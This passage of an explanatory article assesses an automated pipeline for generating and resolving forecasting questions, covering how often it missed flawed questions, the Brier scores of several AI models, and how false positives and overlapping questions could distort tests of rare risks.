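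The expert thought three of the 100 questions needed annulling, which suggests a rate of about 4% for the whole set, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. But the system annulled only five of the 1,499 questions (0.3%), so it probably missed most of the bad ones. The main model tended to rely on short extracts from search results without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed that source. In a separate review, human forecasters considered about 8% of a sample ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

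Even so, the questions distinguished between better and worse forecasters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got an average Brier score of 0.134, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 0.149, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got 0.179. About 29% of the questions resolved Yes, so answering 29% every time would have scored 0.206. The system also saves a lot of human time. The expert took 13 minutes per question, so the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

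A 5% error rate is tolerable for comparing forecasters on ordinary questions but could ruin a test of rare risks. Suppose 1 in 1,000 events on a list happens, and the agents wrongly mark 1% of the others as having happened. The list will have about ten false Yes answers for every correct one. A forecaster who correctly gave each event a 0.1% chance would seem to have greatly underestimated the risks. Someone would have to check every Yes answer by hand, which is feasible because there would be few.

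Questions generated automatically in large numbers can also overlap. Bosse and colleagues found no exact duplicates in their checks, but 121 of the questions were about diplomacy in the Gaza war, and one ceasefire could affect many of them. A set of 1,000 questions about next year's AI models would have the same problem.
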